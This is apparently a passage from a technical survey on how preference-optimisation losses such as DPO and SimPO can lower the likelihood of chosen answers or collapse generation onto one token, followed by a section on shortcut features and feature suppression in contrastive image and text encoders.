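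| | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −45 | 5 | 0.693 |
| Both answers fall | −60 | −80 | 20 | 0.201 |
| Only the rejected answer falls | −40 | −60 | 20 | 0.201 |

Both results have the same loss, but in the first the chosen answer has become about 485 million times less likely. Because probabilities sum to one, the probability that the chosen and rejected answers lost must have gone to other answers, which the dataset may not contain.

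### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the name "likelihood displacement" to a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers even though the loss decreases. They call the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their simplest experiment used statements that a model must agree or disagree with in one token. After a round of SFT, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time, with one pair of tokens. The table gives the chosen token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

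| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of Sure; Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of No; Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of No; yes, Yeah |

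When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants of the chosen token, but when they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

This can happen because the output layer computes each token's raw score as the inner product of that token's vector with the hidden state. To raise *No* above *Never*, training moves the hidden state along the vector for *No* minus the vector for *Never*. Suppose these vectors had only one coordinate, for agreement, with *Yes* at 1, *No* at −1 and *Never* at −1.5. The difference is then +0.5, so the hidden state moves towards agreement. If the three tokens start out equally likely and only the hidden state moves, a small step changes their log-probabilities in the proportions +0.75 for *Yes*, −0.25 for *No* and −0.5 for *Never*. The step widens the gap between *No* and *Never*, but it also makes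 the model more likely to output *Yes*.

Longer answers also depend on the hidden states at each of their tokens. Razin and colleagues simplified the problem by treating every hidden state as a free parameter, and derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^{c}_k,\ \sum_k h^{r}_k \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^{c}_k \Big\|^2$$

Here $h^{c}_k$ and $h^{r}_k$ are the hidden states from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen and the rejected answer. The score is positive when the sum of the rejected answer's hidden states, projected onto the sum of the chosen answer's hidden states, is longer than the chosen sum itself. In that case, lowering the rejected answer's likelihood tends to reduce the chosen answer's likelihood by more than training directly on the chosen answer raises it.

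To test the measure, they sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by CHES score and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's score, the more the likelihood of its chosen answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Neither the number of edits separating the two answers nor the similarity of their last hidden states predicted the fall. However, CHES partly measures length. Over 99 per cent of the inner products between hidden states in Llama 3 8B were positive, so a longer rejected answer raises the score by adding positive terms. For the next experiment, they divided the score by length.

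That experiment was meant to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge model marked which were refusals. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen answer; otherwise, a reward model ranked the two. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma 2B, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Both models already refused often, so in more than 70 per cent of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training on these pairs lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, and probability shifted to compliant answers. Training on pairs without a refusal also lowered the refusal rate, so having two answers of the same type mattered more than which type it was.

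This is the clearest case of harm from displacement, but the data were unusually likely to produce it. Razin and colleagues note that preference training routinely improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting.

### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, described the coupling between the two answers without reference to hidden states. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to all the model's weights. A small DPO update changes the log-probabilities by approximately

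$$\Delta \log \pi(y_c) \approx C\,\big(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r\big) \qquad\qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_r) \approx C\,\big(g_c \cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size and the current margin. The inner product $g_c \cdot g_r$ measures how much the two answers rely on the same weights. If it is smaller than both squared lengths, the chosen answer rises and the rejected one falls. If it lies between them, both answers move in the same direction. The margin grows either way.

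Suppose $\|g_c\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_r\|^2 = 9$ and $g_c \cdot g_r = 5$. The chosen answer's log-probability changes by $4 - 5 = -1$ and the rejected answer's by $5 - 9 = -4$, in units of $C$. With the two lengths swapped, both log-probabilities rise, which is a problem if the model should never give the rejected answer. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected gradient is often the longer one, so both log-probabilities often fall together. In their tests on summaries that people had compared, both tended to fall under DPO.

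They also trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer became more likely. When the same words followed both labels, the chosen answer became less likely, and its likelihood fell further when the shared ending was longer. In their theoretical account, the shared words are easier to predict after the correct label than after the wrong one. Less predictable tokens have larger gradients, so the gradient that lowers the likelihood of the shared ending in the rejected answer outweighs the one that raises it in the chosen answer.

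Yuan and colleagues' result for one-token answers is compatible with the experiment in which *Yes* lost to its own variants, because their proof assumes that hidden states are frozen and only the output layer is trained. Each token's vector then moves separately, so similarity between tokens does no harm. It does harm when the hidden state moves, because that changes every token's score at once. Real training changes both the output layer and the hidden states, so the chosen answer's likelihood may not rise even when the two answers differ by only one token.

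Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, extended the formula to about a dozen preference losses. Each loss multiplies the chosen gradient by a weight $d_c$ and the rejected one by a weight $d_r$, and DPO sets the two equal. When the gradients are positively correlated, the chosen answer does not fall and the rejected one does not rise as long as

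$$\frac{g_c \cdot g_r}{\|g_c\|^2} \;\leq\; \frac{d_c}{d_r} \;\leq\; \frac{\|g_r\|^2}{g_c \cdot g_r}$$

In the example above, the ratio must lie between 1.25 and 1.8, so DPO's ratio of 1 is too low. With a ratio of 1.5, the chosen answer changes by $1.5 \times 4 - 5 = +1$ and the rejected one by $1.5 \times 5 - 9 = -1.5$. Chen and colleagues adjust the weights during training to keep the ratio in this range, and report better benchmark results in several settings. They do not claim that preserving the chosen answer is always best.

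### The squeezing effect

Entanglement explains why the chosen answer's probability falls, but not where that probability goes. Ren and Sutherland (2024) showed in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that pushing down an already unlikely answer shifts probability mostly to the model's most likely output and makes everything else less likely.

The cause is the softmax function, which turns raw scores into probabilities. When gradient descent lowers the log-probability of one option, the raw score of each other option rises in proportion to its own current probability. The table shows one such step, of size 1, on four options.

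| Option | Before (%) | After pushing down D (%) | After pushing down A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80.3 | 59.5 |
| B | 20 | 13.9 | 28.0 |
| C | 9 | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| D | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Pushing down D frees less than one percentage point of probability, but A gains ten points, nearly all from B and C. If B is the chosen answer, it loses almost a third of its probability. Pushing down A, the most likely answer, raises the probability of all the others. Rejected answers are more often like A when the model wrote them itself, and more often like D when they come from other models. Ren and Sutherland give this as one reason DPO tends to work better on a model's own answers.

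DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, and at the first token where the answers differ this cancels the squeeze. Both pushes act on the same distribution $\pi$ there. If $e_c$ and $e_r$ are vectors with a 1 in the place of the chosen and the rejected token and zeros elsewhere, the change in raw scores is proportional to

$$(e_c - \pi) - (e_r - \pi) = e_c - e_r$$

Where the preferred and rejected answers first differ, DPO directly changes only the scores of the two differing tokens, because its pushes on all other tokens cancel. From the next token on, the model is continuing two different texts, so the pushes act on different distributions and no longer cancel. Squeezing in DPO therefore comes mainly from the later tokens of long answers and from changes that spread between contexts through shared weights.

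Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. During eight epochs of DPO, the log-probability of every answer they tracked fell, including paraphrases of the chosen one. Only the text made of the model's most likely token at each step became more likely, with its log-probability rising from −113 to −63. Eight epochs is far longer than usual, so a normal run would produce smaller changes. To counter the effect, they fine-tuned the model on both the chosen and rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected one was no longer unlikely when DPO began. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the baseline's in 69 per cent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60 per cent of those judged by Claude.

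Later papers mostly confirm and extend this mechanism. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced squeezing in a plain softmax classifier that involves no language. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the effect reinforces itself, because DPO keeps making the rejected answer less likely. *ACPO* (2026) found that in DPO on models that read images and text, the chosen answer's implicit reward rose at first but declined markedly after step 1,000. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces squeezing to errors that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply, and reduces it with a method that avoids steeply curved regions. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same effect in reinforcement learning, where penalising a token mostly benefits tokens that are already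 likely and can suppress rarer but valid lines of reasoning. Removing the pairwise loss therefore does not remove the problem if training still pushes down unlikely tokens.

The accounts seem to disagree about which preference pairs make the chosen answer's likelihood fall. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several papers that blame pairs of similar answers, although they measure similarity differently. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) blames easy negatives, which the model already rates far below the chosen answer. These explanations can both be right. Similar answers share weights, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the other's. Lowering the probability of a very unlikely rejected answer shifts probability to the model's most likely answer, even if the rejected answer has little in common with the chosen one. *Normalized Rewards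 for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the fall in likelihood to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses, so a large drop in an answer's total log-probability need not mean that probability fell throughout the answer.

Falling likelihoods alone are a poor measure of harm. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites four papers that found DPO tends to degrade performance in mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct, so lost probability is likely to go to a wrong one. But *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's push towards preferred answers from its push against rejected ones, and suggests that the latter may help explain why DPO generalises better than SFT.

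### A shared offset that ruins generation

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) traced an extreme form of the problem to a single vector. They fed the same texts to a model before and after preference training and subtracted the old final hidden state from the new one at every token. The common-mode offset, $\bar{b}$, is the average of these differences over the tokens of a set of rejected answers. The residual at each position is the difference there minus $\bar{b}$.

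The output layer multiplies every hidden state by a matrix $W$, so an offset $\bar{b}$ shared by all hidden states adds the same vector, $W\bar{b}$, to the raw token scores at every position of every text. If one entry of this vector is large enough, its token gets the highest score at every position, and the model repeats it.

In their main experiment, they trained Llama 2 7B on 5,383 lists of four driving decisions, ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be. They used a Plackett-Luce ranking loss on the average log-probability per token, with no reference model. After training, the model put the best answer first in 99.5 per cent of 600 unseen lists, but 96 per cent of its sampled texts were degenerate, mostly repetitions of the token "textt". Of the probability that training took from other tokens, 89 per cent went to that token.

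The same loss collapsed 14 of 17 base-model lineages, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, within 18 passes over the data. Twelve settled on a single token, while Qwen2.5 14B cycled through forms of "collision" and Gemma 2 9B through forms of "crash". Three lineages did not collapse, but Li and colleagues trained two of them, Phi-3-mini and Gemma 2 2B, for only nine passes, so Llama 3.2 3B is the only clear exception. Training all the weights instead of a small adapter gave the same result on Llama 2.

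The base models typically scored the winning token 17 to 39 nats below their preferred token, so this is not ordinary squeezing, which favours tokens that are already likely. (A nat is one unit of natural-log probability, so 17 nats is a factor of about 24 million.) Many of these tokens are rare and have unusually long vectors in the output layer, which makes it easy for an offset to raise their scores. A long vector isn't necessary, though, since Llama 2 collapsed onto the ordinary token "Conf" on UltraFeedback.

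The shared shift barely changed the loss. When Li and colleagues added the trained offset to the base model's hidden states in four collapsing runs, both chosen and rejected scores fell by 15 to 65 nats per token, but the margin between them moved by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats in an average list. They also prove that, for small shifts shared by all positions, the loss changes only with the part of the shift along one direction. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, so shifts in nearly all directions leave the loss unchanged to first order, and the offset lay mostly in those directions.

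Four interventions tested whether the offset causes the collapse.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only the offset, or only the residual | The offset alone put the repeated token on top at nearly every position; the residual alone rarely did |
| Hide the offset from the loss on rejected answers during training | No token took over in the main Llama 2 setting |
| Inject the offset into an untrained base model | The token dominated on every held-out prompt; random vectors of equal length had no such effect |
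| Remove half of the offset's effect from a collapsed model | Degenerate outputs fell from 100 to 0 per cent on 60 prompts |

Injecting the offset without its component along the repeated token's own vector still made the model repeat a token, but a different one. The offset as a whole therefore causes the repetition, and it hardly matters which token is repeated. Removing the offset restored fluent text but not the answer format of the driving task, which the model had never learned. The ranking accuracy of 99.5 per cent had not revealed that failure either.

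### Which losses produce the collapse

Ordinary DPO did not collapse. Li and colleagues explain the difference by how far each loss widens the margin between answers. A logistic loss has little further effect once the margin, multiplied by $\beta$, reaches about 5. Their ranking loss uses $\beta = 0.12$ and averages over tokens, so it widens the margin to about $5/0.12$, or 42 nats per token. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ sums over tokens, so its limit is about 50 nats for the whole answer, or 0.3 nats per token at the average answer length of 182 tokens in their data. The limit for SimPO is about 2.4 nats per token.

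The offset overrides the base model's top token when the advantage it gives another token exceeds the base model's preference for its own top token. The dose is that advantage divided by that preference. In 510 training snapshots, no token dominated while the median dose was below one, although a dose above one did not always lead to collapse. The table shows runs on UltraFeedback pairs, using the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 to measure whether training improved the answers.

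| Loss and starting model | Budget | Offset length | Dose | Degenerate samples (%) | Preferred to starting model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, Llama 2 base | 1× | 84 | 1.92 | 99 | 25 |
| The same with a reference model | 1× | 79 | 1.91 | 99 | 26 |
| SimPO, Llama 2 base, all weights | 1× | 65 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 10 |
| SimPO, Llama 2 base, all weights | 3× | 85 | 1.29 | 80 | 7 |
| SimPO, Llama 3 8B after SFT | 1× | 33 | 0.15 | 1.3 | 63 |
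| SimPO, Llama 3 8B after SFT | 3× | 77 | 0.19 | 0 | 34 |
| DPO, Llama 2 base | 1× | 14 | 0.08 | 3 | 68 |
| DPO, Llama 2 base | 3× | 44 | 0.12 | 1 | 66 |

A reference model did not prevent the collapse, so DPO's protection at its usual setting comes from the modest margin it requires. At that setting, the offset still grew with more training, but it stayed small and did not favour any particular token.

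All but the two Llama 3 8B runs also skipped the usual SFT stage. Those two did not collapse, even after nine passes over the data. SFT had widened the gap that an offset must overcome, but by at most 22 per cent, so Li and colleagues expect it to delay a collapse rather than prevent it, though they did not observe a delayed collapse. Apart from the main settings, each result comes from a single run.

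SimPO damaged the model in a second way. When training started from a base model, the samples became strings of unrelated words, with no single token dominating. Adding only SimPO's offset to the base model did not reproduce this, so the offset does not explain all the damage from overly aggressive training.

The length-normalised DPO in OLMo 3 lies between these cases. With $\beta = 5$, its loss would saturate at about 1 nat per token, well below the level at which Li and colleagues saw collapse. They did see diffuse damage from per-token losses with $\beta$ of 1 and 10, but those runs started from base models and had no reference model. OLMo 3's benchmark gains after DPO suggest that it did not suffer serious damage of this kind.

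Across the 17 Llama 2 runs on UltraFeedback, the runs that ranked held-out pairs more accurately tended to produce worse answers. The rank correlation between ranking accuracy and the judge's preference was −0.78, and it was −0.79 with a second reward model. Much of this correlation comes from the difference between gentle and aggressive training. Five runs beat the base model on more than 60 per cent of prompts, three of them DPO runs and two with a strong likelihood term, and these five had the lowest ranking accuracy, 63 to 64 per cent. The SimPO runs after SFT are better evidence because they differ only in the amount of training. Their accuracy rose from 67 to 75 per cent as the share of their answers that the judge preferred fell from 63 to 34 per cent. No human judged the answers, but the result is enough to show that ranking accuracy is a bad criterion for when to stop training.

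### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to add a term that rewards the chosen answer's own log-probability. The loss then no longer depends only on differences between the chosen and rejected answers, and in Yuan and colleagues' formula the term gives more weight to the chosen answer's gradient. In their tests, losses with such a term consistently raised the chosen answer's log-probability. Adding such a term also stopped refusal rates from falling in Razin and colleagues' experiment, although the rates rose further when they trained only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores.

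DPO-Positive, a 2024 variant of DPO, acts only when the chosen answer falls below its probability under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log w_\theta(y_c) - \beta \log w_\theta(y_r) - \lambda \max\big(0,\, -\log w_\theta(y_c)\big)\Big)$$

With $\beta = \lambda = 0.1$, this loss is different for the two results in the first table. When only the rejected answer's log-probability falls, the penalty is zero and the loss remains 0.201. When the chosen answer's log-probability falls from −40 to −60, the penalty is 2, which lowers the expression in brackets from 1.5 to −0.5 and raises the loss to 0.974, higher than before training. But because the penalty is part of the margin, a large enough fall in the rejected answer's log-probability can still outweigh it.

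*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead looks for replacements for DPO's divergence penalty that do not drive both probabilities towards zero. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* adds a regularising term that kept the chosen answers' likelihood roughly steady when used with DPO (tested below as N-DPO).

Li and colleagues act on the hidden states in two ways. First, they centre the states by subtracting the offset before computing the loss on rejected answers, so enlarging the offset does not lower that loss. Second, they add a penalty that limits either the offset's length or its largest effects on the vocabulary. On the driving data, they also keep a likelihood term. The table compares remedies on Llama 2 7B at three times the basic budget, all added to the per-token ranking loss.

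| Remedy | Lost probability that went to one token (%) | Degenerate samples (%) | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term | 71 | 2 | 0.97 |
| N-DPO | 78 | 18 | 0.96 |
| DPO-Positive | 81 | 24 | 0.96 |
| Likelihood term, centring and penalty | 20 | 6–12 | 0.95 |

Only the full recipe stopped a rare token from absorbing most of the lost probability, and it did so on three other base models too. But the likelihood term alone gave the fewest degenerate samples. With that term alone, the rare token still takes over, but at positions after the end of the answer, where the term has no effect and a user who reads only the answer will not notice. On UltraFeedback, the judge preferred the full recipe's answers to the base model's on 65 per cent of prompts, compared with 64 per cent for the likelihood term alone and 20 per cent for centring alone. The likelihood term evidently accounts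 for most of the improvement in ordinary answers, while offset control prevents the takeover that the likelihood term leaves in place.

At six times the basic training budget, penalising the offset was no longer enough in two OLMo models, because the residual then made unwanted tokens more likely. Penalising the residual too fixed this in OLMo 3 but not in OLMo 2. For standard preference training, ordinary DPO's low demand is a simpler safeguard than either penalty.

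### A different fault from dimensional collapse

A shared offset, like the narrow cone described earlier, does not reduce the number of dimensions in use. Effective rank stays the same if the calculation first subtracts the average vector, but without that step it can come out far too low. Suppose hidden states vary equally along 100 directions, with a variance of 1 in each, and training adds a shared offset of length 100 along one of them. The variance-based rank is still 100 after centring, but about 1.1 without it.

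The offset is closer to anisotropy and to CLIP's modality gap, which also cancels out of the loss. The output resembles complete collapse, since the model writes the same token whatever the prompt. But the hidden states still differ between prompts, and removing the offset restores fluent text. If an encoder had mapped every input to the same vector, those differences could not be recovered.

The offset also appears without contrastive training. When Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the chosen answers alone, the offset had length 56 and was nearly identical for chosen and rejected texts, but it raised no token by more than 3.4 nats. The ranking loss determines how large the offset grows and which tokens it raises.

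Developers can monitor the offset with two checkpoints and a set of texts. In seven of the nine lineages with frequent snapshots, the entry of $W\bar{b}$ for the token that later took over was already among the eight largest up to 1,200 steps earlier. Li and colleagues found this only by looking back over finished runs, so they have not shown how often this signal would give a false alarm.

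## Shortcut features in image and text encoders

Relying on shortcut features is a separate problem from dimensional collapse. An encoder can use every available dimension and still fail to capture most of what its users care about. Effective rank measures how widely the vectors spread, but not which features cause the spread. In a set of animal photographs, the spread could come from the animals or just as easily from a number stamped in the corner of each image.

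### Shortcuts and suppressed features

A shortcut feature is a property that predicts the training label but is not what the designers wanted the network to learn. In contrastive learning, the label is which item matches which. Feature suppression means learning one predictive feature at the expense of another. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) defines it precisely for images with several independent features. For example, an encoder suppresses shape if its output vectors have the same distribution whatever the shape, and it distinguishes shape if it always maps different shapes to separate regions of the vector space. Most real encoders fall between these extremes, so experimenters usually measure how well a linear probe can predict each feature from the vectors.

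The suppressed feature may be as useful as the one that replaces it, and neither has to be spurious. In Trifeature, an artificial dataset, every image has one of ten colours, one of ten textures and one of ten shapes, all chosen independently. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, trained encoders on it with SimCLR and with MoCo-v2, a related method that keeps negatives from earlier batches. A linear probe on SimCLR's vectors identified the colour in 100 per cent of images and the texture in 92 per cent, but the shape in only 44 per cent. With MoCo-v2 the figures were 100, 99 and 85 per cent, and guessing would give 10 per cent for each feature. Colour is a real property of these images, but an encoder that represents colour well and shape badly is a poor choice for recognising shapes.

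### Why a minimal loss allows suppression

Better optimisation does not necessarily prevent suppression. Suppose that an image's colour and shape are each a random point on a sphere in 128 dimensions, and that augmentation leaves both recognisable. An encoder that outputs only the colour gives two augmented copies of an image the same vector, so the alignment loss is zero. Its vectors cover the sphere evenly, so the uniformity loss is −3.94, the lowest value possible in 128 dimensions. An encoder that outputs only the shape does equally well. Both reach the minimum of InfoNCE with unlimited negatives and have an effective rank of 128.

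Robinson and colleagues prove more generally that, under the same assumption that features are spread evenly over a sphere, for every feature there is an optimal encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it. Real features are rarely distributed this way, so the theorem does not predict which ones a trained encoder will suppress.

Their experiments suggest that an encoder with a lower loss can even be worse. Among 33 SimCLR encoders trained on Trifeature with different settings, those with a lower InfoNCE loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs with handwritten digits pasted over them, those with a lower loss tended to recognise the digits better and the objects worse.

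### How the pairs decide what is worth learning

A feature lowers the contrastive loss when positive pairs share it and negatives mostly don't. An early example of an unintended feature came from a related training task. In 2015, Doersch, Gupta and Efros trained a network to predict the relative position of two patches from the same photograph, hoping it would learn to recognise objects and their parts. The network could partly solve the task using chromatic aberration, the colour fringing caused by a lens bending different wavelengths by different amounts. The fringing varies with distance from the centre of the photograph, so it reveals where a patch came from. Removing some of the colour information weakened the cue.

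Colour is also a shortcut in SimCLR. Two random crops of the same photograph usually have similar colour distributions, unlike crops of different photographs, so an encoder can match crops by colour without recognising what they show. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, describe this as competition between colour distribution and object class. SimCLR's random colour shifts make two crops of the same photograph differ in colour, and its representations are much worse without them.

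The negatives determine which details are redundant. *Reducing Predictive Feature Suppression in Resource-Constrained Contrastive Image-Caption Retrieval* (2022) gives the example of a small batch with one picture of a kitten and one of a dog. The words "kitten" and "dog" are enough to match each caption to its picture, so training does little to preserve the other details, even if a later search depends on them. CLIP's weak sensitivity to word order may have a similar cause, since few batches contain two captions with the same words in a different order.

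A short calculation shows how quickly a shortcut can make everything else redundant. Suppose it takes $V$ equally likely values and augmentation never changes it. An encoder that recognises only the shortcut cannot tell the positive from the negatives that share its value, of which there are about $K/V$. At a low enough temperature, the other negatives hardly matter, and the average loss is at most about

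$$\log\left(1 + \frac{K}{V}\right)$$

The table applies this to a SimCLR batch of 1,024 photographs, in which each copy has 2,046 negatives.

| Bits in the shortcut | Number of values | Loss from the shortcut alone, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.62 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.17 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.10 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.06 |

Once an encoder uses a 15-bit shortcut, the loss is so low that recognising objects would barely reduce it further, and almost no gradient remains for learning to recognise them.

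### Digits and random bits

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of a shortcut feature directly by giving each image a random number, written in binary as extra channels alongside red, green and blue. Augmentation left these channels unchanged, so both copies of an image carried the same number. A few bits sharply reduced linear-probe accuracy on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the encoder ignored the picture completely before the number reached 15 bits.

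Changing the batch size or the form of the contrastive loss did not solve the problem. Each extra bit doubles the batch size an encoder needs to keep learning, and 30 bits would require more than a billion images per batch. The random bits did far less harm to a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its whole input and so cannot meet its objective with the random bits alone.

In a more natural test, Chen and colleagues placed two handwritten digits on each canvas, kept one at 20 by 20 pixels and enlarged the other. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on the small digit, in per cent.

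| Width of the larger digit (pixels) | Supervised training | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 98.7 |
| 40 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.3 |
| 60 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 24.9 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 39.9 | 20.3 |

An untrained network scored about 17 per cent on the small digit, so at a temperature of 0.2 the encoder learned almost nothing about that digit once the large digit was three times as wide. Accuracy on the large digit stayed above 97 per cent. SimCLR's accuracy held up with eight digits of equal size on the canvas, so the number of objects was not the cause.

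Supervised training avoided the problem here because its labels also rewarded recognizing the small digit. When Chen and colleagues pasted digits onto ImageNet photographs, a network trained on object labels lost little accuracy. But SimCLR's object recognition fell sharply as they increased the number of distinct digits, while its digit recognition improved. SimCLR trains without labels, so nothing in its training marks the objects as more important than the digits.

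### Implicit feature modification

A lower temperature preserved the small digit for longer because it gives more weight to the negatives most similar to the input, which the dominant feature fails to separate from it. But lowering the temperature may also make the encoder represent another feature less well. On Trifeature, Robinson and colleagues found that encoders trained at high temperatures represented colour well but shape and texture badly, and that low temperatures reversed this. Choosing harder negatives had a similar effect to lowering the temperature.

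A second theorem explains the trade-off. If the input, its positive and all its negatives have the same colour, colour cannot help to find the positive. The loss is then lowest when the vectors for images of each colour spread evenly over the entire sphere. This gives the vectors the same distribution for every colour, so the encoder suppresses colour.

Implicit feature modification is their attempt to make an encoder learn new features without losing the old ones. Instead of editing images, it shifts their vectors by a distance $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss most. For the positive, that direction is away from the input's vector, and for each negative it is towards it. The modified loss is therefore easy to compute:

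$$\mathcal{L}_{\varepsilon} = -\log \frac{\exp((s^{+}-\varepsilon)/\tau)}{\exp((s^{+}-\varepsilon)/\tau) + \sum_{k}\exp((s^{-}_{k}+\varepsilon)/\tau)}$$

Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary InfoNCE loss. In the earlier example at a temperature of 0.1, the ordinary loss was 0.128. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowers the positive's similarity from 0.8 to 0.7 and raises the negatives' similarities from 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.2. The probability of the positive falls from 0.880 to 0.498, and the loss rises to 0.697. An input that the encoder had almost solved with its current features has a substantial gradient again.

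With a single negative, the modified loss is $-\log\sigma\big((s^{+}-s^{-}-2\varepsilon)/\tau\big)$. The term $2\varepsilon/\tau$ corresponds to the fixed gap $\gamma$ in SimPO. This loss is limited because it requires a wider gap for every pair without identifying which feature is the shortcut. The encoder may widen the gap by learning a new feature or by relying more heavily on the one it already uses.

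On Trifeature, the method improved accuracy for colour, texture and shape together at all three temperatures that Robinson and colleagues tried. The gains on ordinary photographs were small, with accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rising from 80.4 to 81.1 per cent, averaged over five runs. On lung scans, a linear readout could explain 62 per cent of the variation in one measure of lung function, up from 57 per cent.

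Zhang and colleagues avoid the trade-off by training several encoders in sequence. After each stage, they cluster the images by their vectors and train the next encoder only with negatives from the input's cluster. The images in a cluster share the features that earlier encoders learned, so the new encoder has to find others. Joining the vectors from all stages keeps the earlier features. On MMVP, a test built from pairs of images that CLIP tends to confuse, the method raised the average score from 20.0 to 32.6 per cent.

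### Simplicity bias

If some optimal encoders learn a feature and others suppress it, the loss alone cannot determine which kind training produces. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) attribute the outcome to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions among the many that fit the data. They measure simplicity by the overall size of the weights and analyse linear encoders trained with a loss closely related to InfoNCE.

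When the output has too few dimensions for all the features, the optimal encoder with the smallest weights keeps the features that vary most between images and drops the rest. If the object class varies less than the background, this encoder drops the object class, although another optimal encoder would keep it. When Xue and colleagues trained linear encoders by gradient descent, the results matched this prediction.

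The obvious remedy for suppression is a wider output. On CIFAR-100 with one random bit added to each image, widening the network raised accuracy on the 100 classes from 11.7 to 38.5 per cent. But a wider network would probably have been more accurate without the random bit too, so the gain overstates how much widening reduced suppression.

Extra dimensions do not always help. Suppose every training image has its own irrelevant feature, and augmentation slightly disturbs the object class but leaves the irrelevant feature intact. Xue and colleagues prove that the smallest-weight optimal encoder then ignores object class completely, however many dimensions it has. Similarly, in the random-bit experiments, widening the output did not help once the number had 15 bits. Xue and colleagues' theory suggests using augmentation that disturbs the irrelevant feature more than the object class.

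It is less certain that gradient descent finds the smallest-weight solution in deep networks. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about this even for simpler problems of the same mathematical type.

They also found that features can disappear after an encoder has learned them. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 broad categories, and they trained a network on it with a contrastive loss that treated all images in the same category as positives. Accuracy on the 100 classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the 20 categories kept improving. Adding the ordinary contrastive loss, which separates every image from every other, raised the final accuracy on the 100 classes from 26 to 41 per cent. Training with labels can therefore protect a feature from suppression, but it can also suppress distinctions within a labelled category.

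### Shortcuts in sentences and captions

Sentence length is a possible shortcut in unsupervised SimCSE. Both members of a positive pair are the same sentence, so they always have the same number of words, while most other sentences in the batch are longer or shorter. Wu and colleagues pointed this out in 2021 and proposed a variant, ESimCSE, which repeats some words in one copy so that the lengths differ. ESimCSE raised a BERT encoder's agreement with human similarity ratings by about two points, but it also uses more negatives, so length does not account for the whole gain. Two copies of a sentence also share all their words, which gives the encoder many other surface cues.

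Image-caption pairs make controlled tests easier. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024), Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues gave each image a unique number, which they overlaid on the image as handwritten digits and appended to its captions. They fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and trained VSE++, a smaller image-text model, on them from scratch. When the test pairs also had numbers, both models matched every image with its captions.

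The next table gives results on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, using test pairs without numbers. The score is the sum of six retrieval success rates, with a maximum of 600. Latent target decoding makes the caption encoder's vector hold enough information to reconstruct a separate sentence encoder's output for the same caption.

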